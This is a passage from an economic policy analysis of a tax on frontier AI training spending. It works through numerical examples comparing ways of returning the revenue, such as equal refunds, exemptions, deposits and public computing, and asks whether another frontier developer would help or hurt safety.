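| Firms | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Training spending per firm | $10bn | $8bn | $8bn | $6.4bn | $8.4bn |
| Total training spending | $40bn | $32bn | $32bn | $32bn | $33.7bn |
| Profit left per firm | 0 | 0 | $2bn | 0 | 0 |
| Price of a unit of service (no tax = 100) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 95 |

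A 25 percent rate is too low to bring in a fifth firm. With five firms, each would spend about $7.3 billion on training and earn only $6.4 billion, so one would stay out. The refund then gives each of the four established firms $2 billion in extra profit. A 42 percent rate limits competitive spending on training enough for another firm to enter.

In practice, the rate would have to be higher than 42 percent, because a firm that pays an extra dollar of tax gets a fifth of it back. If firms take this into account, the fifth firm breaks even only at a rate of about 53 percent.

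Equal refunds also attract companies that only claim to be developers. If ten companies registered without training anything, the $13.5 billion of revenue would be divided among 15. Each of the five real developers would get back $0.9 billion of the $2.7 billion it had paid, and at least one would leave. Without those ten, the fast follower in the earlier example, which spends $620 million on training, would pay about $260 million in tax and receive more than $2 billion. A minimum model size for refunds would stop this, but developers just below the minimum would get nothing, which would reward them for training larger models. A minimum level of ability would pay developers to reach the abilities the tax is meant to discourage.

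An exempt amount avoids these false claims. If the first $6.4 billion of training spending were exempt and anything above that were taxed at 42 percent, five firms would each spend exactly $6.4 billion and pay no tax. The tax would work as a soft limit on training budgets. But legislators would need to know the right amount, and it would soon be out of date in a market where budgets grow several-fold a year.

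### Other ways to return the money

A refund in proportion to sales, the closest equivalent to Sweden's refund, leaves four firms in the example. It works like a subsidy on each unit sold, so competing firms pass it on to customers as lower prices. It does little for an entrant that pays its training tax years before its first sale. Lower prices also lead people to use the models more, which is a drawback if much of the harm comes from use.

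Refunds for safety spending would make precautions cheaper, but if the government refunded half, a developer could gain $50 million by relabelling $100 million of ordinary engineering as safety work. Faivre and Cen discuss a lower tax for systems that pass safety benchmarks, but warn that firms might pass them while barely changing the underlying risk. In Gan's model, racing laboratories also speed up when safety work makes speed less dangerous, which cancels part of the benefit.

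Bornstein and Bedi also suggest that developers pay a deposit and get it back with interest if their model causes no safety problems for a set period. This rewards results instead of spending, but it is hard on new firms. If the government returned a $100 million deposit after two years with 5 percent annual interest, the developer would receive about $110 million. An established developer that borrowed the deposit at 6 percent a year would owe its lenders about $2 million more than that. An entrant whose investors want a 20 percent annual return would be about $34 million short.

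Public computing power helps newcomers more directly. SB 53 sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing service. In the example, a 25 percent tax raises $8 billion and cuts total training spending by the same amount. If the government spent the $8 billion on computing for a new frontier developer, the total would return to $40 billion, with five large training runs rather than four. It could instead reserve the computers for safety research and smaller models, but that would not add a frontier developer.

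Paying the tax revenue to the public leaves the number of firms at four. The payments compensate the people who bear the risk, and companies have no reason to enter just to collect them. Some of the revenue could also fund oversight. Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, in fiscal year 2026. One percent of $8 billion would be $80 million, eight times that amount.

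### Whether the government wants another developer

A designer must decide whether another frontier developer would be good or bad for safety before choosing among these refunds. In the example, four developers would spend a total of $28 billion on training if the government kept the 42 percent tax. If it returned the money in equal shares, five developers would spend a total of $32 billion.

The five models would each be about 9 percent worse than models trained without a tax, compared with about 8 percent for the four. If danger rises steeply with capability, the refund might reduce risk slightly, despite the extra training run. If every frontier run is about equally dangerous, the refund raises the risk by a quarter. It would also spread less money over more firms, the opposite of what is optimal in some racing models. But it would add a rival that could test the others' models and offer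 an alternative if one of them abused its position.
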